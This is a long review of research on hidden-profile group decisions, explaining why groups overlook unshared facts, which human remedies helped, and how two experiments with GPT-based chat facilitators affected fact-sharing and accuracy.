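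Sheets worked so well for Lightle and colleagues because their groups also had a checklist, with a space for every characteristic of every candidate, and an agreed formula for adding up the result. An empty space showed them that a fact was missing, and anyone with the right sheet could fill it. Bowman's groups had 28 facts about each drug but no checklist or formula. Sheets prevent people from forgetting or misremembering a fact, but they don't give anyone a reason to read it out or ensure that members give it proper weight once they hear it.

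Laboratory groups that work from memory therefore probably exaggerate the role of memory in these failures, since people at real meetings can usually bring their documents. A fairer test of an AI facilitator would use groups whose members have their notes and still don't use them. Even without access to those notes, the facilitator could imitate the checklist by posting a grid of options and topics, marking the empty cells, and asking members to compare it with their notes. But it would have to build the grid from the conversation, so a topic that only one person knows about would not appear until that person mentioned it.

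## Why do groups choose wrongly when the facts are out?

Getting every fact into the discussion does not guarantee the right choice, because people often keep the preference they formed beforehand. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, showed this with participants who worked alone. Each participant read part of the information about some job candidates and formed a preference. They then read what looked like the record of a three-person discussion, in which the members mentioned every fact but reached no decision. The participants rated each fact for importance, accuracy and how far it counted for or against the candidate, then chose a candidate. Most of those whose initial information had been misleading still missed the best candidate, although they now had all the facts and nobody was pressing them to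 agree.

One comparison group started with facts that already favoured the best candidate, and the other read the record without any earlier information. Most people in both groups chose correctly, so the record was probably not too confusing.

### Sticking with a first choice

The 2003 design left two other explanations open. Readers may have trusted the shared facts more because the other members confirmed all of them in the record. Most of those facts supported the decoy. Facts are also harder to compare in a record of a conversation than in a list. Faulmüller and colleagues tested each explanation in turn.

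Their first experiment kept the written record, in which the confirmed facts always favoured candidate B. The starting facts favoured A (the best candidate), B or C, depending on the condition. The table gives the final choices of the 75 students in the analysis.

| Candidate favoured by the starting facts | Chose A (best) | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 38% | 58% | 4% |
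| C | 23% | 19% | 58% |

If confirmation had caused the failures, people who began with C should have moved towards B. Few did, and people kept their first choice at the same rate, 58%, whether or not the confirmed facts supported it.

The second experiment replaced the record with three plain lists, one for each imaginary group member. Together the lists contained all 45 facts, but each list alone favoured the decoy.

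| What people did before the final choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose, then read the other two | 25% (4 of 16 people) |
| Read all three lists together, with no earlier choice | 78% (14 of 18 people) |
| Read one complete list | 87% (13 of 15 people) |
| Read one list each, chose, then discussed in threes | 7% (1 of 15 groups) |
| Read the complete list, chose, then discussed in threes | 100% (5 of 5 groups) |

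People in the first two rows read the same lists, but those who had to choose after the first list did far worse. The early choice may not explain the whole difference, because this group also read one list before the others. The experimenters labelled that list "Your information", which may have made it seem more trustworthy.

The estimate that almost half of groups would fail even after full disclosure comes from the 25% in the first row. If each member of a group of three has a 25% chance of identifying the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The other 42% of groups would fail even if a single correct member always persuaded the others. If groups followed the majority instead, only 16% would succeed.

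These percentages are rough. By a standard calculation, 4 correct answers from 16 people are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 50%, which puts the failure rate under the more generous rule between 13% and 72%. The estimate of group failure also assumes that members decide separately, whereas in a real discussion one person's reasoning might help another see the answer. It still shows that a group can fail for this reason alone. The real groups did much worse than the 58%, so either they also left out facts or members who saw the right answer failed to persuade the rest.

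The tendency may be stronger in some people than in others. In *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2021) combined nine of their studies of individual decisions and found that women's decisions improved more than men's after they saw the full information. Earlier research had not predicted this difference.

### Doubting the facts that don't fit

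People can discount an inconvenient fact even when their pride isn't at stake. They tend to accept facts that fit their existing view without checking them, but they examine contradicting facts more closely and so find more weaknesses. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that participants rated supporting facts as more credible and more important than contradicting ones, and that this difference helped explain why they kept their first choice.

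Later evidence is less clear. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) gave students a sheet on which two applicants for a travel agency job looked about equally good. After each student had chosen one, the experimenters gave them three more sheets, supposedly from the other people in the room, which always made the rejected applicant the better one. The students rated every fact, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of 28 people who had no preference.

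The 116 students in the analysis favoured facts that supported their choice, but this bias was clear only for shared facts. For the unshared facts, which they needed to change their minds, the average bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Rothmund and colleagues point out that the bias on shared facts may cause the preference rather than result from it, since somebody who values experience will prefer the experienced applicant from the start.

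People also give more weight to a fact that contradicts their preference when other group members can confirm it. In *Social validation in group decision making* (Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008), participants chose between two candidates and then read a discussion record in which the experimenters varied which facts the other members confirmed. Confirmation gave contradicting facts more influence on how suitable the candidates seemed, but made no difference to supporting facts, which people accepted anyway. Mojzisch and colleagues repeated the result face to face with 80 male students, using two actors as the other group members.

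In a hidden profile, the facts that should change members' minds are the ones that most need confirming, but only one person holds each of them. Documents might provide that confirmation. Mojzisch and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which unshared facts had more influence on decisions when groups could ask to see written records. An AI facilitator could ask the speaker to quote the source of a surprising fact, which would help others judge it without relying on the speaker's word.

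### Learning what the others prefer

People also pay less attention to facts once they know what everybody else wants. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) begins with three experiments on individuals. Some participants were told their fellow group members' preferences, which were invented. All participants then read the information that the other members supposedly held. Those who had been told the preferences were less likely to find the best candidate, even when one of the other members supposedly favoured that candidate.

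A memory test suggested that participants who knew other members' preferences had paid less attention to the relevant facts, according to *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010). Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations, that people were defending their own position and that the preferences were simply more information to absorb. They then found the same harm in 60 groups of three who talked face to face. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2012 report by Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch in which 22% of groups solved the task after exchanging preferences, compared with 55% of groups that did not exchange them.

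Knowing that others agree may harm decisions more than knowing their preferences as such. Before handing over the extra sheets, Rothmund and colleagues told some students that two of the other three members shared their preference, told others that all three disagreed with them, and told the rest nothing. In the first group, 22% then chose correctly, compared with 56% in the second and 53% in the third. Students who believed they were in the majority also rated unshared facts with more bias than those who thought they were in the minority, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

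The 56% may overstate how many students the facts persuaded, because the three people who supposedly disagreed all preferred the right applicant, and some students may simply have gone along with them. Even the 53% is no better than choosing between two applicants at random. Telling students that one applicant was demonstrably better did not help either. Of those students, 41% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those told that it was a matter of judgement. But the assurance only slightly changed what students believed about the task, so a more convincing one might work better.

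Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start with members exchanging preferences. If that is even roughly right, an AI facilitator that waits for members to speak first will often be too late to prevent the harm this exchange does.

### Hearing the same fact again

A fact should count once, however often people mention it. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, tested whether people can follow this rule without a discussion to distract them or an earlier preference to defend. Participants listened alone to recorded descriptions of four people who wanted to move into a shared flat. The recording included every fact, but some came up two or three times in slightly different words. For example, four of the ten statements about one applicant, B, repeated facts already given.

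The table shows the facts and the average ratings (0 to 100) in the first experiment. The warning told participants not to let repeated statements affect their ratings.

| Applicant | Different facts (good, bad) | Statements heard (good, bad) | Rating without repeats | Rating with repeats | Rating with repeats and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 46 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 3, 3 | 7, 3 | 46 | 56 | 60 |
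| C | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 59 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 6, 2 | 6, 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

Without repeats, D was well ahead of B. With them, B drew level, and the warning did nothing to correct this.

In that experiment, different voices repeated the facts, so listeners could have taken the repeats as independent confirmation. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the same voice repeated each fact. D came first again, but B still scored higher than C despite having fewer good points and more bad ones. A warning worked reasonably well only in the third experiment, where it explained that particular flatmates were repeating facts out of self-interest, for instance because one of them wanted B's help with homework. Ratings improved a lot, but listeners still remembered more of the repeated facts (11%) than of the others (5%).

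The experiments show that repetition can mislead people who have no stake in the outcome. Better memory for the repeated facts may not be the cause, because the people who remembered them best did not reliably give the most biased ratings. Listeners heard recordings and had nothing to look back at, but a written list might make repeats easier to discount. Groups repeat shared facts more than unshared ones, so in a hidden profile task repetition usually helps the decoy. A facilitator that keeps posting a growing list of pros and cons might add to the problem, because the facts that come up first will appear in the most lists.

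### More exchange without better decisions

Long before language models, researchers tried to get more facts into discussions by having members type their comments into a shared program, called a group support system. Dennis (1996), in *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, compared groups that used one with groups that talked. The typing groups exchanged about 50% more information, which was enough for every group to identify the best option, but only one group chose it.

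Dennis suggests several reasons. Members may have been unable to combine the new facts with what they already knew, or too busy using the program to think about them. The program also hid who wrote each comment and delayed replies, which may have made new facts less believable. Typed comments may also stand out less than spoken ones. The experiment cannot show which of these reasons are right, but it does show that coverage of the facts cannot be used as a substitute for measuring decision quality.

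In a second comparison, Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997) found in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* that groups exchanged more information when they used the program, but only groups with a clear majority and minority made better decisions. Groups without that split took longer and decided worse. Dennis and colleagues attribute the better decisions to the minority, which could use the program to overcome the pull of the majority's preference, and the worse ones mainly to members not using the facts they received.

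The advocacy procedure described earlier, in which members took turns arguing for each option, also did not clearly improve decisions, although it brought out more unshared facts. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, advocacy groups mentioned 44% of their unshared facts, compared with 38% for free discussion groups. Only 7% of the 84 hidden profile decisions across both kinds of group were correct, and no group found the best option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start.

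That failure is weaker evidence than the one Dennis reports, because the advocacy groups may not have heard enough. The best option had nine good points, all unshared, and three bad points, all shared. The decoy had six good points, all shared, and six bad points, all unshared. Advocacy groups mentioned 76% of shared facts. If they were equally likely to mention good and bad points, an average discussion contained about 4.0 good and 2.3 bad points about the best option, and 4.6 good and 2.6 bad points about the decoy. Counting only the points mentioned, the decoy was slightly ahead. A member who also remembered everything on their own sheet would have put the best option slightly ahead. Some of these groups may therefore have weighed what they heard fairly and still chosen wrongly.

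### Do groups that mention more unshared facts choose better?

Winquist and Larson found that groups made better decisions about the teaching award when they discussed more unshared facts. A year later, both worked on a study that found no such relation, *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy* (Lavery, Franz and colleagues, 1999). In that study, 39 groups of three judged how likely each of 36 imaginary high school dropouts was to return to school. On the hidden profile cases, members' accuracy before discussion predicted the group's accuracy, but the amount of unshared information discussed did not. Lavery and colleagues concluded that the main role of discussion was to combine members' opinions into one.

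The type of answer is one likely reason for the difference. Two people who put a dropout's chances at 30% and 60% can agree on 45% without exchanging any facts, but two people who favour different professors have no midpoint to settle on, so they have some reason to ask for evidence. Groups also had 36 cases to get through, which probably encouraged such shortcuts. It is also easier to tell that a fact counts in a professor's favour than to work out how many points it should add to a probability.

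The strength of members' first preferences may also matter. Winquist and Larson gave each member equal amounts of information favouring each of the two professors, so a few new facts could decide the choice. In the advocacy experiment, by contrast, all three members preferred the decoy in 64 of the 84 cases. Their first preferences strongly predicted the decision, and the share of unshared facts mentioned added almost nothing to the prediction. *Information sampling and group decision making* offers this contrast as a possible explanation. Nobody has confirmed it by varying both first preferences and the type of answer in one experiment.

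Across earlier studies, coverage and decision quality had a correlation of 0.56, which suggests that Winquist and Larson's result is closer to the usual one. But that average could include tasks on which extra facts hardly matter, and a test of an AI facilitator might use one of them.

### Testing whether groups use what they hear

An AI facilitator that only raises coverage should not be expected to make a group as accurate as the full-information condition. On the task with three lists, individuals who had all the information from the start chose correctly 87% of the time, but those who received the rest after making a first choice were right only 25% of the time. The 25% figure is the better guide to what disclosure alone can achieve. Researchers could measure the equivalent figure for their own task by letting some groups form preferences, giving every member the complete list, and then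 letting them talk without the AI.

Asking participants to choose before the discussion may make the task harder, because they may become committed to their early choice. Researchers need early choices as a baseline, but they could get them from separate participants who read the same sheets and never join a group.

If an AI facilitator doubles the number of unshared facts mentioned but a group's decision stays the same, the group may still not have heard enough facts, or it may have heard enough and not used them. Researchers can tell which by comparing the group's decision with the surfaced-facts choice, the option that the scoring rule picks from the mentioned facts alone. The facilitator needs to ask better questions if the group lacked facts, and to help it reconsider its first choice if it had enough.

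## What helped human groups before language models?

Groups do better when their members disagree at the start, even if none of them prefers the best option. The evidence for initial disagreement is stronger than for any other remedy, but nobody can make like-minded people disagree on request. The other remedies are easier to apply, but most either raise coverage or improve information use and don't clearly do both.

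### Real disagreement

Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985, but they had tried to create it only indirectly, by giving members different facts. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues later calculated, in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), that members' preferences had followed the intended pattern in at most 15 of the 1985 groups, about a quarter of the total.

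In one experiment, groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups whose members all preferred the same candidate chose the best one. Of the groups split two to one, 5% chose the best candidate, as did 50% of the groups in which each member preferred a different candidate. But with only three candidates, one member of each of those last groups must have preferred the best one. The 50% could therefore be due to that person's advocacy rather than to disagreement in general.

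Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this problem by adding a fourth candidate. Students had to choose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good and six bad. Each student received only some of these facts, which showed three good and three bad points for the best candidate but four good and two bad for every rival. The students studied their facts, recorded a preference and handed in their papers. The experimenters then formed groups of three based on those preferences, so they could control who disagreed without changing what anyone knew.

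| Members' first preferences | Correct decisions | Unshared facts mentioned | Average discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 7% | 42% | 15 minutes |
| Two for one wrong candidate, one for another | 28% | 57% | 24 minutes |
| Three different wrong candidates | 25% | 59% | 27 minutes |
| Two for a wrong candidate, one for the best | 65% | 56% | 23 minutes |
| Two different wrong candidates and the best | 59% | 63% | 28 minutes |

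All 19 groups with full information chose correctly. With a hidden profile, 2 of 28 like-minded groups (7%) chose correctly. So did 12 of 46 groups (26%) whose members preferred different wrong candidates, and 26 of 42 (62%) in which one member already preferred the best candidate. Whether the group split two to one or three ways made no difference.

The 26% is barely above chance, since a group guessing among four candidates would be right 25% of the time. Disagreement seems mainly to have kept groups from settling immediately on a shared mistake. The comparison with like-minded groups is also fragile, because the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance if one more like-minded group had succeeded.

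The benefit of one member already preferring the best option is much better established. These members had no more information than the others, but they kept the best candidate under discussion. Their groups mentioned 77% of the facts about that candidate, compared with 58% in the other divided groups and 46% in the like-minded groups. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign preferences, so students who preferred the best candidate despite misleading facts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how they weighed the facts.

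Disagreement clearly raised coverage of unshared facts, but it also raised coverage of shared facts, from 67% to between 76% and 87%, so the imbalance between the two hardly changed. When repeating facts, like-minded groups favoured shared facts and facts that supported the speaker's preference. Both biases were much weaker in divided groups.

Information use probably improved as well. If members had mentioned good and bad points at the same rate, the facts heard would have put the best candidate about one point ahead of each rival in an average like-minded group, and about two points ahead in groups divided among wrong candidates. The true leads were probably smaller, since people tend to mention facts that support their favourite. Still, a success rate of 7% suggests that many like-minded groups had heard enough to doubt their choice and made it anyway.

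Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that how much groups discussed the best candidate statistically accounted for the effect of disagreement on their decisions. This fits their theory, but it doesn't show that the discussion caused the decisions, because a group that is starting to favor a candidate will also talk about that candidate more.

### Assigned disagreement

Few organisations can choose committee members based on their preferences, and a standing board cannot change its membership for every decision. Instead, organisations usually assign someone to play devil's advocate.

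In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared the use of a devil's advocate with real disagreement. Their three-person groups were either like-minded or split into a majority and a minority, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking only for information that supported the option they favoured. The members' confidence helped explain the result. The experiment measured how groups looked for information, so we can't infer from it how often a devil's advocate would lead a group to the best option in a hidden profile task.

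Devil's advocates have improved group decisions in many other experiments, but *Information sampling and group decision making* points out that everyone in those experiments received the same information. The technique may have helped each person think harder about facts they already had, which is not enough when other group members hold the decisive facts.

The advocacy procedure described earlier is another form of assigned disagreement. Groups using it completed four tasks in a row, because people may need practice before they can argue convincingly for something they don't believe. With practice, these groups mentioned more unshared facts, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

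An AI facilitator cannot create real disagreement, but it could draw out the reasons for existing disagreement before members drop it. For example, it could ask members privately which option they prefer and invite those in the minority to give their reasons first. It should not announce that most members agree, since people who believe they are in the majority make worse use of new facts. However, even asking privately may commit people to their answers.

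### Telling the group that the answer can be proved

In the murder mystery experiment in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, a simple instruction produced one of the largest improvements. When the critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups led to believe they had enough evidence identified the culprit, compared with 35% of those led to believe they did not. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also focused more on the critical clues. The instruction improved the content of the discussion, and it may also have improved how groups used the information, since a group looking for proof has a reason to test each clue against its theory.

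The same belief has helped groups much less when they choose among candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told all their groups that one pilot was clearly the best and that their task was to find that pilot, but the like-minded groups still succeeded only 7% of the time. Rothmund and colleagues also found no benefit from giving individuals a similar assurance. One plausible reason is that a single clue can rule out a suspect, whereas a candidate's good point has to be weighed against everything else.

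An AI facilitator could honestly tell a group that its question has a provable answer only when that is true. Hiring decisions usually have no such answer, and telling a panel that they do could make its members too confident in their choice. The facilitator could instead ask what evidence would change the group's mind, though the murder mystery experiment did not test that.

### Planning when to look again

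People often intend to consider all the evidence but forget when the moment comes. An if-then plan ties the intention to a particular moment. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, asked participants to plan that when they picked up the decision sheet, they would review the advantages of the options they did not prefer. A comparison group wrote down the same advice without specifying when to follow it. Both groups knew the strategy, and everyone could earn extra money for choosing correctly.

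In the first experiment, 51 students worked alone. Each read misleading facts about three job applicants, stated a preference and then watched an animated discussion on a screen in which every fact came up once. Of those with a plan, 48% (14 of 29) then chose the best applicant, compared with 18% (4 of 22) of those without one. Both groups spent about the same time reading. Since every student saw all the facts, the plan must have improved how they used them.

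The second experiment used 28 real groups of three, which had up to six minutes for each of three hidden profile tasks. Groups with a plan made 5 correct decisions out of 42, and the other groups made none. Both sets mentioned similar numbers of unshared facts, but groups with a plan reviewed 31% of the best option's unshared advantages that had come up, compared with 20% for the other groups.

Part of this difference may be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. Across the three tasks, members of the groups with a plan recorded 11 correct preferences before discussion, compared with four in the other groups. The pilot experiment suggests that even one member who starts with the correct preference can make a large difference. Thürmer and colleagues found no statistically significant imbalance, but there were only five successes, and a chance imbalance could account for several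 of them.

Real groups probably got less help from the plan because they had so few facts to review. The best option had nine advantages, and the average group mentioned fewer than three. If groups mentioned good and bad points at equal rates, the facts they heard would have put the decoy option one or two points ahead. Even a group that reviewed those facts perfectly would then usually have chosen the wrong option.

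To check whether the plan simply made people abandon their first choice, Thürmer and colleagues also gave every group a fourth task in which members' own facts already pointed to the best option. All 14 groups with a plan chose correctly, as did 13 of the 14 others, so the plan evidently did not make groups change their minds for no reason. A test of an AI facilitator could include the same check, since a facilitator that objects to every early favourite would do well on hidden profiles but badly on this kind of task.

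### Knowing who knows what

Members can ask better questions if they know where the missing facts are. Thürmer and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart in which assigning expert roles increased the influence of unshared facts. *Information sampling and group decision making* cites a 1996 experiment by Schittekatte in which shared facts dominated less when members were made aware of where to look for unshared ones. Bowman's underlined sheets gave people similar information about their own facts.

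Knowing who is expert in what may help groups with both coverage and use. According to *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013), groups with this knowledge discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it more appropriately and generally perform better. Recognised expertise could partly make up for the lack of confirmation that an unshared fact normally faces. If the others know Z is the group's engineer, they have a reason to believe Z about the bridge even though nobody else can confirm the fact.

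In a related arrangement, one person makes the final decision and everyone else advises. The National Communication Association describes research by Lyn Van Swol in which such groups focused more on unshared facts and were more likely to repeat them. The decision-makers also regarded advisers with more unshared information as more competent. They may have been looking for new information, whereas members of an ordinary group look for agreement.

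Real groups rarely know exactly who knows what, whereas a laboratory experimenter hands out the facts and can tell the group who has which. An AI facilitator that sees only the chat would have to ask each member about their role and sources at the start. The answers would reveal broad areas of knowledge, which may be enough to direct a question to the right person, but a job title won't show that someone happened to hear about a river level yesterday.

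### Ranking every option

A group can overlook the best option because nobody has proposed it. Four of the like-minded groups in the pilot experiment mentioned no facts about the best candidate, and one of them mentioned no facts about any candidate. Its members stated their preferences, saw that they agreed and stopped talking.

A group asked to rank every option has to say something about each one. In *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making*, Hollingshead had groups choose an investment, asking some to rank all the companies and others to pick only the best. The groups also differed in whether they talked face to face or over a computer network, and in whether they could look up their information or had to rely on memory. Groups that ranked the companies face to face were the most likely to find the best one, although most groups in the experiment did not find it.

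Hollingshead argues that ranking helps because it makes groups consider an option that no member initially favours. That should help them use information better and could also bring out more facts about the neglected option. The benefit depended on how the groups communicated, so it may not carry over to the typed discussions in which researchers usually test AI facilitators.

### Leaders who ask and repeat

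The closest human equivalent to an AI facilitator may be a team leader who keeps track of what others say. In the physician teams described earlier, Larson and colleagues found that leaders repeated much more case information than other members did, and repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. In a 1998 paper on teams of the same kind, Larson and colleagues reported that leaders also asked more questions.

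Teams that mentioned more unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses. Repeating facts, whether shared or unshared, swayed the diagnoses but did not make them more accurate. This research therefore supports an AI facilitator that asks for new facts more than one that mostly summarises old ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody assigned some leaders to ask questions and others to stay quiet.

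*Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) found that groups with a participative leader, who encourages everyone to contribute, mentioned more shared and unshared facts than groups with a directive leader, who keeps closer control. Directive leaders repeated more of what people said, especially unshared facts. Which style led to better decisions depended partly on what the leader knew beforehand. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, participative leaders did better when the leader's own facts pointed to a worse option, as they usually do in a hidden profile.

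An AI facilitator can have that problem even if it has no facts of its own. If it judges the options from an early conversation full of shared facts, it will usually pick the decoy. It would then be safer for the AI to keep that judgement to itself, as a participative leader does.

### What did little

General advice to share information has usually not helped. *Information sampling and group decision making* cites a 1995 experiment in which warning members that they held different information did not reduce the dominance of shared facts. Making members accountable for the decision didn't either. Larson and colleagues found that groups brought up facts more slowly when the task seemed more important. Training in group decision-making worked better. Trained groups mentioned more facts, both shared and unshared, and raised the unshared ones earlier than untrained groups, which left them until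 late in the discussion.

In several experiments, including the one by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna in 1989, instructions to collect all the facts before anyone stated a preference left the imbalance between shared and unshared facts unchanged or made it worse. This fits the sampling formula, since getting everyone to mention more facts can add more shared facts than unshared ones.

Structure may still help groups use unshared facts once they hear them. Thürmer and colleagues cite the 2009 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch as showing that unshared information has more influence in structured discussions than in unstructured ones. A norm of criticism may also help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups that valued critical discussion made better decisions on hidden profile tasks.

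Longer or fuller discussion is not enough by itself. Divided groups in the pilot experiment talked for about ten minutes more than like-minded ones, but the extra time was probably a by-product of disagreement, which gives people a reason to examine the facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite other experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding significantly better, and the typing groups that Dennis studied had the same problem.

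### Predictions for an AI facilitator

If an AI facilitator affects groups much as these remedies did, we should expect the following results.

| What the AI facilitator does | Coverage of unshared facts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone to share, or prolongs the discussion | Small rise, with shared facts rising too | Little or no change |
| Argues against the emerging choice | Small rise | Smaller gain than from real disagreement |
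| Asks each member for facts that nobody has mentioned | Clear rise | Some gain, limited by members' first preferences |
| Asks the group to rank every option | More facts about neglected options | Some gain face to face, uncertain in typed chat |
| Asks for a review of rejected options just before the vote | No change | Gain only if enough facts have come out |

The most promising design would ask for missing facts first and then prompt a review before the vote, since each step addresses a failure that the other does not. Thürmer and colleagues suggest combining if-then plans with a method that brings out more information, but they did not test the combination.

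In like-minded groups, real disagreement raised coverage of unshared facts by about 16 points and the rate of correct decisions by 19 points. Assigned advocacy raised coverage by six points and did not clearly change decisions. A facilitator that sees only the chat will probably have an effect between these two. Reliably detecting even a rise in correct decisions from 7% to 26% would require about 60 groups with the facilitator and 60 without, and a smaller effect would require many more.

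Groups in which one member already prefers the best option should benefit most, because the facilitator only has to make sure the others properly consider that person's view. Researchers should report results separately for groups with and without such a member, or at least check that both conditions contain similar numbers of each. If accuracy rises sharply in like-minded groups while coverage and the review of facts stay the same, the facilitator is probably steering the choice in some other way.

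## Do AI facilitators that see only the discussion help?

Two large randomised experiments have tested AI facilitators of this kind on hidden profile tasks, with different results. In the first, groups with an AI facilitator mentioned more facts but chose no better than groups without one, which is broadly consistent with research on human groups. In the second, 57% of groups with an AI facilitator reached the right answer, compared with 33% without one. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap between these results. The two teams also used different rules for what counted as a correct group decision, and the second team's rule makes its gain hard to interpret.

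### Choosing a host city

Alsobay and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, posted the first experiment in 2025 and published it in October 2026. They recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five, some with a sixth person as facilitator. Each group had a minute for introductions, then ten minutes in a text chat to choose among three cities. Members could read their own facts on screen throughout. The same city, the decoy, looked best on all five members' sheets. The researchers asked for "reasonable criteria" but gave no scoring rule, and they paid everyone $3.75 whatever the group chose.

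The groups differed in the help they received:

- 70 groups had no facilitator.
- 71 groups saw a message at the start saying that people might hold different information and should share it.
- 70 groups had a human facilitator, an ordinary participant who saw none of the facts.
- 70 groups had an AI facilitator, the language model GPT-4o, which saw none of the facts either.

The human facilitators got the same instructions as the AI, which were to encourage everyone to contribute and to keep score. The AI posted every 90 seconds, up to six times, and also replied when someone tagged it. Before each post, it received the full transcript, the members' names and the time remaining.

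| | No facilitator | Opening message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | n/a | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the AI clearly raised the number of facts mentioned, by 2.9 facts out of 30 (0.61 standard deviations, a medium to large effect). Groups with AI sent about as many messages as the others, so they mentioned more facts per message.

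The AI seems to have done this by getting silent members to contribute, more than by drawing extra facts from people who were already contributing. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, almost a quarter of whom never used a name. The quietest member of a group with AI added more new facts than the quietest member of an unassisted group, but the most productive member added no more. Among groups in which everyone contributed something, the quietest member's contribution was about the same in every condition.

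Yet the groups with AI did not choose better. About 16 of them picked the best city, compared with 22 of the unassisted groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of six, so a small benefit on this task is possible but a large one is unlikely.

One reason may be that 2.9 extra facts is a small gain. The groups with AI also spread their attention more evenly across the cities, so the gain may have amounted to about one extra fact per city, including the decoy. The count covered all 30 facts, so several members probably already knew some of the extra ones. If groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of those with AI and 60% of those without would have chosen the best city. Most groups, with or without AI, had therefore heard enough to choose correctly but did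 not.

Alsobay and colleagues also estimated how closely decisions followed the facts mentioned. An extra point for the decoy shifted the odds between the decoy and the best city almost twice as much as an extra point for the best city. This fits the earlier evidence that people stick to their first preference. But it is only a correlation, because members who already liked the decoy may also have mentioned more of its good points.

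### Choosing a professor

In November 2026, Córdova and colleagues reported an experiment with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group chose among three candidates for a faculty post, who were rated "average", "good" or "exceptional" on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All members saw the same four attributes, and each saw two more that nobody else did. The candidate with the most exceptional ratings won, and participants had to show that they understood this rule before they could continue. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

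| | Candidate A (best) | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shared attributes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything on member 1's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything on member 2's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Everything on member 3's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

As in other hidden profile tasks, the shared facts favoured candidate C and the full set favoured candidate A. But each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, so no wrong candidate looked best to everyone, and member 1's sheet already favoured A, the correct choice.

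Members recorded a first choice, kept their sheets, talked by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately. Each earned $2.80, plus $1.50 if the group chose correctly. Forty-six groups had no AI. In another 46, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member saw. The last 46 had one AI facilitator that posted to the whole group.

Both kinds of AI facilitator used the language model GPT-5 in two steps. Every ten seconds, a program checked the chat for new messages. If it found one, an evaluator (GPT-5 with one set of instructions) read the transcript and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment:

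- A **summary** scored higher when people were discussing several topics at once or asking what they had covered.
- A **nudge** scored higher when someone had been silent for the last eight to ten lines, or had spoken only in general terms.
- A **devil's advocate** message scored higher when everyone agreed quickly and nobody raised an objection.

Each score was lower if the AI had recently sent a message of the same kind or if the discussion had only just begun. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that kind of message using a second set of instructions, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the AI sent nothing. If anyone posted before the message was sent, the program dropped it and started again. Suppose all three members settle on B within a few lines, and the evaluator scores a summary at 40, a nudge at 30 and a devil's advocate message at 85. The AI would then name an alternative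 to B and give reasons to prefer it.

The AI never saw a rating unless a participant typed it, but the instructions for writing messages listed which attributes members held privately. The group AI could tell that member 3 knew about collaborations, so it could ask member 3 about them. This is more than the chat alone would reveal, and knowing who knows what has helped human groups too.

The AI was also instructed to list in its summaries how many exceptional ratings people had mentioned for each candidate. Under the scoring rule, each summary was in effect a running score. The AI offered no opinion, but it did the counting that members would otherwise have had to do themselves. Almost all participants with an AI facilitator received at least one summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants with a private AI and 76% of those with a group AI. Nudges reached 22% and 59%, respectively.

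| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members voted for the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
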